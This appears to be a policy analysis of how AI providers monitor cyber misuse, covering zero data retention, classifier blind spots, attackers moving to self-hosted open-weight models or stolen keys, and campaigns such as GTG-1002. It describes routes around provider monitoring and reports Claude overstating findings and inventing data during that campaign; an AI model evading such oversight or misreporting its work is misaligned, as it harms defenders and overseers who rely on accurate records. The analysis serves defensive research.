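Zero data retention still leaves some records. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and if a classifier flags a session, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. Reviewers can therefore measure the classifiers' precision but not their recall, because unflagged sessions are not kept. OpenAI's staff cannot review content under zero data retention, except images that may show child sexual abuse. When Google grants zero data retention for OpenAI's flagship models, it still records operational and billing data, such as token counts.

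A classifier can still score a request in memory before the provider discards it. Anthropic tells customers with zero data retention to send the full conversation with each request instead of using its feature that stores the conversation between requests. A classifier that scores an agent's 200th request may therefore have the previous 199 steps as input too. It loses that context if the user starts a new conversation.

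To track an account over time, a provider can count each classifier flag and then delete the flagged text. The count is enough to apply the earlier rule of investigating an account after five flags, but the investigator may have no conversations to read.

Hashes can preserve slightly more information. A hash function turns text into a short fingerprint that is always the same for the same text and is hard to reverse. A provider could hash the web addresses in each request, discard the request, and compare the fingerprints with those of addresses used in known attacks. But hashing protects short or predictable values poorly. The older internet numbering system, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so anyone who obtained the fingerprints could hash every address and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

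An ordinary hash also changes completely if one character changes. Google's logging for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) includes "anonymized shingles", which may be more tolerant. Google does not explain how it makes them, but shingles are usually short, overlapping runs of words that a program can hash separately. If A and B are the sets of shingles from two prompts, a standard measure of their similarity is

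**similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|**

A 100-word prompt contains 98 three-word shingles. Changing one word in the middle alters three of them, so the two versions share 95 of 101 distinct shingles, a similarity of 94%. Comparing shingles could reveal someone sending hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, which Anthropic gives as an example of an attack visible only across requests. It would not link two differently worded steps of an intrusion.

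Customers can also keep their own records. Anthropic offers an export, still in beta, that sends telemetry to a service the customer chooses. An investigator at Anthropic would then have to ask the customer for those records.

### What is lost

Without stored prompts, a provider cannot rescore old traffic to check for instrument drift.

Slow campaigns are also much harder to detect. If no single step scores high enough to be flagged, the counter stays at zero. Storing sessions for thirty days helps only if the steps are close together. An attacker who worked for one day every five weeks would never have unflagged sessions from two different days stored at once.

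Tips lose much of their value for the same reason. Suppose a company discovers an intrusion 60 days after it happened and gives the provider an IP address that leads to an account. Under either arrangement, the provider would no longer have the unflagged sessions from the intrusion. Billing records might show that the account used two million tokens during the intrusion, but not what it used them for.

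### A bound on unseen misuse

Suppose 70% of traffic is readable and one in 10,000 of those conversations is harmful. If c is coverage, r is the rate in the readable part and k is how many times higher the rate is in the unreadable part, then

**true rate = c × r + (1 − c) × k × r**

If harmful conversations are ten times as common in the unreadable part as in the readable part, the readable part contributes 0.7 per 10,000 conversations overall and the unreadable part contributes 3, so the true rate is 3.7 per 10,000.

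| Rate in the unreadable part, relative to the readable part | True rate per 10,000 | Share of all harmful conversations that are unreadable |
|---:|---:|---:|
| One-tenth | 0.73 | 4% |
| Equal | 1.0 | 30% |
| Three times | 1.6 | 56% |
| Ten times | 3.7 | 81% |

Providers cannot tell from readable traffic alone which row is correct. Without an assumption about k, the true rate could be anything from 0.7 in 10,000, if all the unreadable conversations were harmless, to about 3,001 in 10,000, if all were harmful.

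Classifier results from the unreadable part can narrow this range. Suppose a classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate flags about 11 conversations per 10,000 in the readable part. If misuse is ten times as common in the unreadable part, the classifier will flag about 19 per 10,000 there. But it would also flag about 19 if misuse were equally common in both parts and the false-positive rate were 0.18% in the unreadable part, which might happen if more of that traffic were security work. A provider that receives only scores cannot tell these cases apart, but one that keeps flagged content can check how many of the 19 flags are correct, which would be about nine in the first case and only about one in the second.

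Traffic that providers cannot read probably contains less deliberate misuse by account holders. Customers need approval for zero data retention, so the provider usually knows who they are. They also have contracts to lose, so criminals who open disposable accounts are unlikely to be among them. OpenAI also makes these customers responsible for their users' compliance with its policies.

However, attackers have good reason to steal these customers' keys, because investigators would have little to read afterwards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says some of the misuse the company has observed involved stolen enterprise credentials, which are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. An approved company may also pass on requests from thousands of users whom the provider never checked. On balance, the rate of misuse is probably lower in unreadable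 traffic, but the cases there may be more serious and go unnoticed for longer. None of the terms described here give the share of traffic they exempt, so outsiders cannot fill in the value of c.

### The customers' case and the safety case

Microsoft recognises that some customers may not have the right to let it store and review their prompts. Customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. If another company holds their data, customers may also have to notify every client and rewrite contracts. Factory, which builds coding agents, describes its customers' code and data as some of their most valuable intellectual property.

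A central store of conversations is also a target for attackers. Suppose a security team finds five flaws a day and takes 60 days to fix each one. A 30-day store of its sessions would describe 150 unfixed flaws. The exception for flagged content increases the risk, because the sessions that classifiers wrongly flag are mostly security work. Anthropic may keep a wrongly flagged session about an unpatched flaw for two years, even if the customer has zero data retention. To limit the danger, Anthropic allows only a small group of approved reviewers to read stored Fable conversations and records every access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

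Anthropic says that it cannot detect espionage or extortion campaigns by checking each request and then discarding it. OpenAI largely agrees. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's existing checks for customers with zero data retention assess each interaction separately, and that some serious risks appear only across several interactions. Neither company's announcement says how many attacks the company found only because it had stored content, so it is hard to judge how much storing content improves safety.

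### Letting the customer hold the data

OpenAI and Anthropic now both propose that software should analyse stored conversations without the provider's staff reading them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's 30-day rule with Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in August. Under OpenAI's system, the content of customers with zero data retention stays on infrastructure they control. OpenAI's software looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content to appeal.

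Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced in September, similarly let customers keep the data in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys. The software scans a rolling window of traffic and sends its flags to the customer's staff. Anthropic does not require its own employees to review them. It developed the system with more than 100 customers and plans to make it widely available later this fall. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, eight members of a financial-sector security group helped define who would hold the data and keys, and when a person could look.

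These systems should work well against stolen keys, because the customer is the victim, knows what its staff were doing and has good reason to act. But an intruder who has broken into the customer's cloud account might also gain access to the stored conversations. The systems are weaker against a dishonest customer, whose own staff would review the alerts. OpenAI would still receive each alert's category and severity and could restrict the account, but without the content it would have trouble telling an authorized test from an attack. Microsoft warns that detection on Azure "may be less accurate" without human review.

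Separate stores also make it harder to link accounts. An intruder who used access keys stolen from three companies would leave part of the operation in each company's storage, under different encryption keys. The provider could compare alerts or keyed hashes across the three, but its analysts could not read the sessions together. The provider would also depend on customers to report which alerts were correct, and a customer might not want to disclose an embarrassing breach.

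## Offensive use that providers never see

Traffic under zero data retention still passes through a provider's servers, where a classifier can score it. But an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware sends no traffic to the developer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on controlling access to a model, so developers permanently lose these safeguards when they publish the weights. Estimates of this use have to come from tests of the models and from traces that attackers leave elsewhere.

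### What criminal chatbots run on

Criminals have advertised chatbots without safeguards since 2023. Some sellers modify an open-weight model and charge for access to it. Others put a new name and interface on a commercial model, whose provider has telemetry. An attacker can also run an open-weight model privately, without a seller.

| Arrangement | Who could have records of the prompts | Documented case |
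|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model run privately | The attacker, and the owner of any hardware they have broken into | The espionage group UNC6508 |
| Modified open-weight model sold as a service | The seller and any company hosting the service | The first WormGPT |
| Wrapper around a commercial model | The seller and the model's provider | Xanthorox |

Products with the same name can run on either a provider's hosted model or an open-weight model. SlashNext, a security company, reported in 2023 that the first WormGPT ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In 2025, Cato Networks examined two later products with the WormGPT name and found that one relied on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model. xAI could therefore have had telemetry on one of the later products, while the developer of GPT-J had none on the first.

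Xanthorox's sellers described it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI". Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports that it actually ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Google disabled the accounts and projects it had linked to the service. Such a service would look to Google like the resold access described earlier.

UNC6508, a group that Google links to China, attacked US medical facilities and hosted a local AI model in cloud environments it had broken into, according to ITPro. The model's developer would have had no record of this, although the victims or their cloud company might have noticed the computing power the model used.

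Malware can also call a model while it runs. HONESTCUE, which Google found in September 2025, prompts Gemini to generate program code and uses it to download and launch further malware. PROMPTSPY, which infects Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the screen and receives instructions on where to tap. Google can have telemetry on both and still not recognise the misuse. HONESTCUE's prompts are for ordinary-looking programs, and Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks anyone unaware of the malware would be unlikely to judge them malicious.

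PROMPTSTEAL, used by the Russian-linked group APT28, queries open-weight models hosted on Hugging Face, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The models' developers would not see the requests, but the company hosting the models could. An attacker using an open-weight model therefore avoids all monitoring only by also controlling the hardware it runs on.

### How capable the unseen models are

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that it considered candidates for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when they were released. It gave both models 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, with five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each model also attempted the 32-step simulated network described earlier ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. AISI then looked for closed models with similar results and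 counted the months between their release dates and those of the open-weight models.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model behind the frontier released 7 months earlier |

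AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 4 to 7 month range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, whose lag on the network must be longer than seven months. The two ranges overlap, so results from two models are only moderate evidence that the gap is narrowing.

The short tasks provide the study's stronger evidence. When AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. However, only eight of the original 70 tasks were at expert level, so a single task changes the success rate at that level by up to 12.5 percentage points. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or had trouble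 sustaining a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

AISI warns against extending the result to other capabilities, such as biology, and says it does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when frontier models are improving quickly. GLM-5.2 stalled on the network at around step 11, whereas Mythos Preview, which came out about two months earlier, averaged 22 steps.

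A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, supports this caution. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading US models on offensive tasks. Its safeguards also did not stop it from helping with exploit development and offensive operations.

Attackers might choose these models for their low price. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But attackers who paid those prices would be sending prompts to the model's developer, which could record them. To avoid this, they would need suitable hardware to run the model themselves. Google's September threat report, covered in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), names the cost of premium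 models and high-performance computing as one of the main barriers for attackers. UNC6508 avoided that cost by using its victims' computing power.

### Whether unskilled attackers could use them

Unseen models are a greater threat if people with little training can use them to attack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 people below expert level. They attempted three chains of hacking tasks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants had access to AI models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

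AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain, and almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI. Novices seemed to gain most on the easiest chain, where AI raised their completion rate by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for participants with more technical experience.

A second RAND study a month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6 on the same challenges. The agent solved each one in under an hour with prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking, and the total cost was less than $20. The earlier trial measured what people could do with the chatbots of 2025, so it is not evidence that novices gain little from the agents of 2026.

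GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, so it might solve many of RAND's challenges too, although the retest used only Claude models. Refusals also slowed RAND's participants. Half of those with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker privately running an open-weight model with its safeguards removed would face fewer refusals. But both RAND studies used passive targets, so they do not show how a novice would fare against an active defender.

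### What the lag does to early warning

New capabilities usually appear first in closed models, where providers can watch how people use them. Telemetry can therefore warn defenders about attacks that will later be possible on models nobody monitors. AISI describes the interval as preparation time. The warning is useful only if defenders can act on it before open-weight models catch up:

**time to spare = lag − delay before the warning − time needed to respond**

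Suppose a provider needs two months to notice a new kind of attack and warn defenders, who then need three months to protect their systems. The defenders finish five months early if the lag is ten months, but a month late if it is four. The deadline may be slightly later than the lag implies, because attackers also need time to set up a new model.

Public reports often take much longer than two months. Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted as early as December 2025, and its study of 832 banned accounts, published in June 2026, goes back to March 2025. An attack first carried out with Opus 4.6 in February might have been possible with GLM-5.2 before the public read about it. Anthropic also shares intelligence privately with governments and other companies, which should warn some defenders earlier.

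Strong safeguards make this kind of warning less informative, because defenders learn little from blocked requests about what attackers could have achieved. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, so defenders have no examples from those models of how criminals would use them in a real intrusion. The first examples could come from an open-weight model of similar ability, when it is too late to prepare. Defenders would have to rely on pre-release tests and the work of verified security teams to anticipate those attacks.

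### Whether bans move attackers elsewhere

Displacement occurs when a banned or blocked attacker continues with another model instead of giving up. A provider that sees misuse fall therefore can't tell from its own telemetry whether attackers have stopped or moved elsewhere. If it bans 100 attackers and finds that 40 return with new accounts, the other 60 may have stopped, moved to a competitor or started running an open-weight model.

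A ban can still prevent some intrusions if the attackers it displaces move to a weaker model. If the 60 missing attackers would have succeeded 40% of the time, they would have carried out 24 intrusions. If all of them moved to an open-weight model that cut their success rate to 25%, they would carry out 15. The ban would have prevented nine intrusions, but a provider that assumed all 60 had stopped would count 24.

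Cases documented so far suggest that many attackers work hard to keep using commercial models. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described state-linked groups trying to open premium accounts automatically and pool accounts from several providers, partly to limit the effect of bans. Anthropic found attackers continuing on stolen keys, as described earlier. Sophos saw sellers on underground markets offering access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and the offers quickly attracted interest. If open-weight models were an equally good substitute, attackers would have less reason to buy or steal this access.

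NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, which covers a November report from Google, describes criminals who broke into cloud environments to use the victims' computing power and model quotas. Fraudulent charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in one day and, in the worst cases, reached $1 million before the victims regained control.

Other attackers use several models. Help Net Security describes a Chinese-linked espionage group that could switch between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. If one provider banned the group, it could move its requests to another provider that also monitors traffic. The November report describes an attack system called exploit_agent that connects to both frontier and local models. Its operator would need to change little to continue with the local models after losing access to the commercial ones.

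These cases show that attackers can switch, but not how often a ban causes them to. Providers supply much of the evidence and cannot observe attackers who leave, so the cases over-represent those who stay with commercial models. Investigators found no malicious cases on Fable or Mythos, possibly in part because attackers moved to Anthropic's less restricted models.

A direct test would follow known groups after a ban by looking for the same servers, malware or targets in later attacks. Providers have the account records, while security companies and victims have most of the evidence from the attacks. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that they build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. It could show whether a group kept attacking after it disappeared from a provider's telemetry, but often not which model the group used next.

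### Evidence from outside the providers

Incident responders investigate break-ins at the victim's end, so they can find attacks regardless of which model the attacker used. In one case from the second quarter of 2026, Google's Mandiant team found that an attacker had used a coding chatbot and agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents ran in the victim's cloud environment. If an attacker runs the model on their own computer, responders may find only the resulting commands, which a person or an ordinary script could also have produced. Responders also see only intrusions that somebody has noticed and asked them to investigate.

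Attackers can reveal their tools by mistakenly leaving servers exposed. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed test server. Another exposed server held the Recon framework, including its agents' instructions and memory files. That server later managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Such evidence can show which models attackers use, but it over-represents careless attackers.

Malware repositories, where security companies and the public upload suspicious files, are good for finding programs that call a model while they run, because the files may contain the prompts or the model's address. They are much less useful when an attacker uses a model to write a program in advance. In May, Google reported an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a web administration tool and concluded with high confidence that a model had helped to find and exploit the flaw. Its evidence included textbook-style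 code, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Google did not believe the attackers had used Gemini, but did not identify another model. Code style can suggest that a model wrote a program, but it doesn't show where the model ran, and rewriting the code removes the clues.

Public exploit code is also becoming a less reliable source of evidence. After developers patched two flaws in the PHP programming language on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared. Google thinks AI models probably wrote them. NTN24 reports that defenders had to check them while also looking for real attacks. A count of AI-written exploits would include many that do not work.

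A honeypot is a decoy system that nobody has a legitimate reason to enter. Researchers can use one to look for AI agents by planting text that a language model might obey but a person or a fixed script would ignore, and timing the visitor's response. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Palisade Research reported eight potential AI agents among about eight million attempted attacks over roughly three months. That early trial provides little evidence about the agents of 2026. The method also misses agents that ignore the planted text, attackers who choose specific targets, and anyone who uses a model only to prepare an attack. When it detects an agent, it may not reveal whether the model is commercial or private.

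Criminal forums show what attackers want to buy and what sellers charge, but an advert is poor evidence of what a product contains, as the Xanthorox case shows. Monitoring forums also misses groups that build their own tools and have no reason to discuss them.

Breach statistics cover many more attacks, but they rarely establish how much AI contributed. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* cites the security company CrowdStrike's count of an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" from 2024 to 2025, and notes that most of these attacks relied on existing methods. The category is based on whether the attacker uses AI, so the count could rise when an active group starts using AI for translation, even if it carries out no more intrusions.

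Verizon's annual breach report is larger and slower. According to PT Security's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. For the first time, exploiting software flaws was the most common way in, at 31% of breaches. AI may have contributed, but the percentage alone cannot show whether it did. When Verizon published the report in May 2026, the newest breaches in it were almost seven months old, as long as the upper end of AISI's estimated lag.

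Verizon's section on attackers' use of AI largely draws on the same source as Anthropic's findings from its own telemetry, so it adds little independent support for them. The blog jcmunera.pages.dev reports that the section analyses 793 people or groups whom Anthropic had acted against for misusing Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. Guru and colleagues confirm that some results from their study of banned accounts went into Verizon's report.

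One of the report's more reassuring results has the same limitation. According to theCUBE Research, fewer than 2.5% of the observations of AI-assisted malware development involved less common techniques with few earlier examples. This suggests that the attackers Anthropic caught were mostly using AI to speed up familiar work. The sample could not have included attackers who used only privately run models.

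## What users achieve beyond the tests

A model's evaluated capability is usually below the most it could do, because no evaluator finds the best scaffold or pays for unlimited attempts. Evaluators call the difference the elicitation gap. Realized capability, or what users achieve in practice, varies between users.

Suppose a model completes 30% of attacks in a test and could complete 70% with the best possible setup. A well-organized criminal group using the model might complete 50%, and a beginner 10%. The test would understate the danger from the group and overstate it from the beginner. An expert could exceed 70% by doing the parts the model fails at, so what users achieve depends on the person as well as the model.

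### Token budgets and checkpoints

The Last Ones is AISI's simulated corporate network, with about 20 machines in four segments. The attack has 32 steps and starts from a foothold inside the network. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions, even for models that can take over the whole network with a larger budget.

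AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take skilled people longer. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. On its suite of shorter tasks, AISI estimates how long a task can be, in expert time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure probably involves some extrapolation, because AISI has put the longest task in the suite at 12 hours.

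The score can also change when a developer updates a model without renaming it. The table shows results for two checkpoints of Mythos Preview (versions saved at different points in its development) and for two other models on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems. Each attempt at The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | The Last Ones: completions | Cooling Tower: completions |
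|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not reported |

The rise from three completions to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least that much by chance about 37% of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that partners also received the newer checkpoint, so they may have had a stronger model than the one in AISI's first published evaluation.

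More tokens may not close the rest of the gap. After testing the first checkpoint, AISI expected its performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. But McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that the newer checkpoint levelled off before that limit, completing most but not all of the 32 steps on average. Three of the other four models they tested on this network were still improving at the limit. They caution that a model might do better with another scaffold or other tools, so a plateau does not show the most it could do.

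### What users add and what stops them

Attackers can try many times and choose among targets. If a model succeeds in 30% of independent attempts, five attempts give it an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts on one company are not independent, because they may all fail for the same reason or alert its security staff. An attacker who tries 30 companies once each avoids much of this problem and needs only a few to be vulnerable.

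Users can also give a model information that was not provided in the test. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a benchmark of 287 attack chains, each set in four versions of a network. Four AI agents did substantially better when the researchers told them which services the targets ran and which known flaws those services had. A user who has already studied a network can give a model the same information. The surrounding network also affected the results. Success fell by about 10 percentage points from the setting labelled "none" to the one labelled "high", and the median number of tool calls rose by 51% to 74%.

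Active defences can hold users back in ways that AISI's undefended ranges do not measure. Irregular, which tests the security abilities of AI models, came closer to real conditions in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, although it tested systems rather than live organizations. It gave Astra current software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, but it solved none of the challenges in the hardest group. On separate evasion tasks, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%.

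OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems", given the right tools and access. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. These statements can both be true if many well-protected systems are not fully hardened. In one of Irregular's examples, Astra ran its own code through a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which isolates web content from the rest of the computer. Against an ordinary installation, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

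### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known evidence of what attackers achieve with a deployed model comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to target roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002.

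Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting data, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on review.

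Measured by time, the human share of the work in these examples was between about 1% and 14%, somewhat below the 10% to 20% that Anthropic estimates for the whole campaign. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, but did not publish a formula. The human share would be tiny if measured by requests, because Claude sent several per second at its busiest, but much larger if measured by important decisions. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that outside researchers doubted the estimate.

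Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic gives no rate for these false claims. An analyst monitoring the campaign who took Claude's claims at face value would overestimate what it achieved.

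GTG-1002 used custom software to connect Claude to ordinary open-source security tools, which made up most of its scaffold. The software tracked each attack across sessions and assigned tasks to several Claude agents. Guru and colleagues argue that the group stood out because its agents linked techniques into a continuous operation, not because they used unusually many. MITRE ATT&CK has no category for this linking, so counting techniques would not detect it.

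### GTG-20006 and public attack scaffolds

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes another campaign by the Russian-linked group that reached victims through hotel Wi-Fi, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware and, if one did, modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Defenders have traditionally slowed attackers by forcing them to replace tools by hand, and this workflow automated much of that work.

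People still made each targeting decision and directed the intrusions. Anthropic found that the group targeted more than 20 organizations, but that number includes those that appeared in the group's planning and reconnaissance as well as in live attacks. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20, which could suggest more than 20 break-ins. Anthropic gives a firmer count for one part of the operation, in which the group stole email records from at least eight organizations.

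Attackers no longer have to build their own scaffolds. According to Anthropic, several operations in the September report ran on public attack frameworks such as PentAGI, or on modified versions of them. These frameworks reproduce much of the scaffolding that GTG-1002 had to develop. A developer that tests a model only with a simple scaffold may therefore underestimate what an attacker can do with freely available software.

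### Whether the campaigns exceeded the tests

Anthropic's reports don't allow a direct comparison between what users achieved and how the models performed in tests, because neither report names the exact model versions involved. For GTG-1002, the closest available comparison is Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month Anthropic detected the campaign. AISI gave it five runs of up to 100 million tokens each on The Last Ones, and it did not complete the test in any of them. McFadyen and colleagues found that its progress levelled off within that budget, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further.

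The campaign could succeed despite that result because its conditions for success were different. To complete The Last Ones, a model has to finish all 32 steps without help. GTG-1002 could succeed by breaking into a few of about 30 organizations, with people approving the main steps and checking Claude's claims. Its intrusions may also have needed fewer steps. The campaign therefore plausibly achieved more than an unassisted model from that period could in tests, but it does not show that Claude alone could do more than the tests indicated.

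There is even less evidence that GTG-20006 exceeded the tests. Its most striking achievement was evading security products, which AISI's ranges do not contain. Anthropic does not report how often the rebuilt malware worked or how long each rebuild took. It says capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders can deploy them. The case is a reason for range tests to cover evasion of security products, but it does not show how good Claude was at it.

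Anthropic's published cases are not typical, but a single well-verified case would be enough to show that a test had understated a model's ability. The analyst would need to know which model the attacker used and how much of the work humans did.

### Measures from telemetry

A provider can compare campaigns more systematically by recording the same few measures for each. The examples below all come from Anthropic's two reports. Each measure can count different things as the same.

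| Measure | Example | What it can mix up |
|---|---|---|
| Stages completed | GTG-20006 used AI from reconnaissance to maintaining access | Real progress and the model's false claims of progress |
| Longest run without human input | GTG-10007 had 13 agents collecting documents on a schedule | Difficult independent work and simple repetition |
| Human interventions per target | GTG-1002's operators gave approval at the main decision points | Expert guidance and routine approval |
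| Confirmed compromises | GTG-50029 gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets | The model's ability and the weakness of the targets |
| Time from access to theft | GTG-50014 needed only hours in one breach | A fast attacker and one who began with powerful credentials |

The number of attack stages completed resembles the step count on a cyber range, so it is the easiest measure to compare with a test. To confirm a stage, an analyst needs tool output that shows the result, such as a successful login, not just the model's summary. Even then, the count can be too low, because an attacker may complete a stage with another program, or a classifier may block a stage that the model could have completed.

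Analysts should measure the longest run in tool calls as well as hours, because an agent can wait hours for one scan to finish. They also need to know which messages came from a person, because a scaffold can send the model automatic instructions that look like a user's messages, which makes an autonomous run look closely supervised. Anthropic notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious compromises in its report, so long runs are not necessarily the most harmful.

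Automatic messages also distort the number of human interventions. This number counts a click of approval the same as an instruction that restarts a stalled attack. A better record would note what each intervention changed. If an operator approved ten of Claude's plans and rewrote two, the rewrites would be stronger evidence that Claude needed help. One instruction can also affect several targets, so dividing the number of interventions by the number of targets makes each intrusion look more autonomous than it was.

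Confirmed compromises are the strongest evidence of harm, but success rates are hard to compare. GTG-50029, the hacktivist who attacked European political organizations, got into at least a third of the tracked targets, while GTG-1002 got into a handful of about 30 targets. The hacktivist may have had a better model or scaffold, or easier targets. Success rates also depend on how analysts define a target. Counting every organization an attacker scanned could sharply lower the rate without any change in the attacks.

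If a provider bans slow attackers before they steal anything, the average time it records from break-in to theft will be too short. Suppose three intrusions would take 3, 6 and 40 hours, but the provider bans each account 24 hours after the break-in. It records only the first two thefts and calculates an average of 4.5 hours instead of about 16. It can reduce this error by recording the third intrusion as "more than 24 hours" and reporting the median, which is 6 hours.

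None of these measures shows how much the model improved the result, because the provider rarely knows what the same attacker would have done without it. A group that steals data three hours after breaking in might have needed four hours or three days without AI.

### Discoveries by defenders

Providers can measure what users achieve in lawful security work by counting confirmed vulnerability discoveries. These are easier to verify than successful criminal attacks, because a software maintainer can reproduce a reported flaw and fix it, whereas a criminal has no reason to tell a provider which attacks worked. AISI used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, and every model found something worth fixing. It did this in a staging environment (a copy used for testing) with the same detection systems and defences as the live version, so the exercise is a useful complement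 to tests on cyber ranges without defenders.

Confirmation matters because models can report flaws that do not exist or that nobody can exploit. Anthropic says one GTG-10007 workflow produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-day findings (flaws unknown to the vendor) in a month. Until someone confirms them, they are weaker evidence than the database vulnerability that Astra found in Irregular's tests, which was reproducible in several release lines, including the latest available.

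Confirmation also takes time. Suppose defenders submit 200 reports in a month and, when the provider counts them, maintainers have confirmed 60, rejected 40 and not yet decided on the other 100. The confirmation rate is 60% among assessed reports, but the rate for all 200 could end up between 30% and 80%. The provider should wait for more decisions before concluding that the model has become better or worse.

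A rise in confirmed discoveries can also come from more people searching, weaker software or a larger token budget. The provider can count discoveries per hour of work or per million tokens, and report severe flaws separately from minor ones. The discovery rate does not show how well a model would perform in an intrusion, where the user also has to reach the vulnerable system and avoid detection. Defenders may do better than attackers because they know their own systems, or worse because they stop once they have proved a flaw exists.

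### Rebuilding the scaffold in the laboratory

A provider that finds a surprisingly successful campaign can test whether the scaffold explains the success. Researchers rebuild the scaffold in a closed network and rerun the original evaluation with and without it. They should use the same model checkpoint, tasks and safeguard settings in both runs. Otherwise, an improvement from a newer checkpoint could look like an effect of the scaffold.

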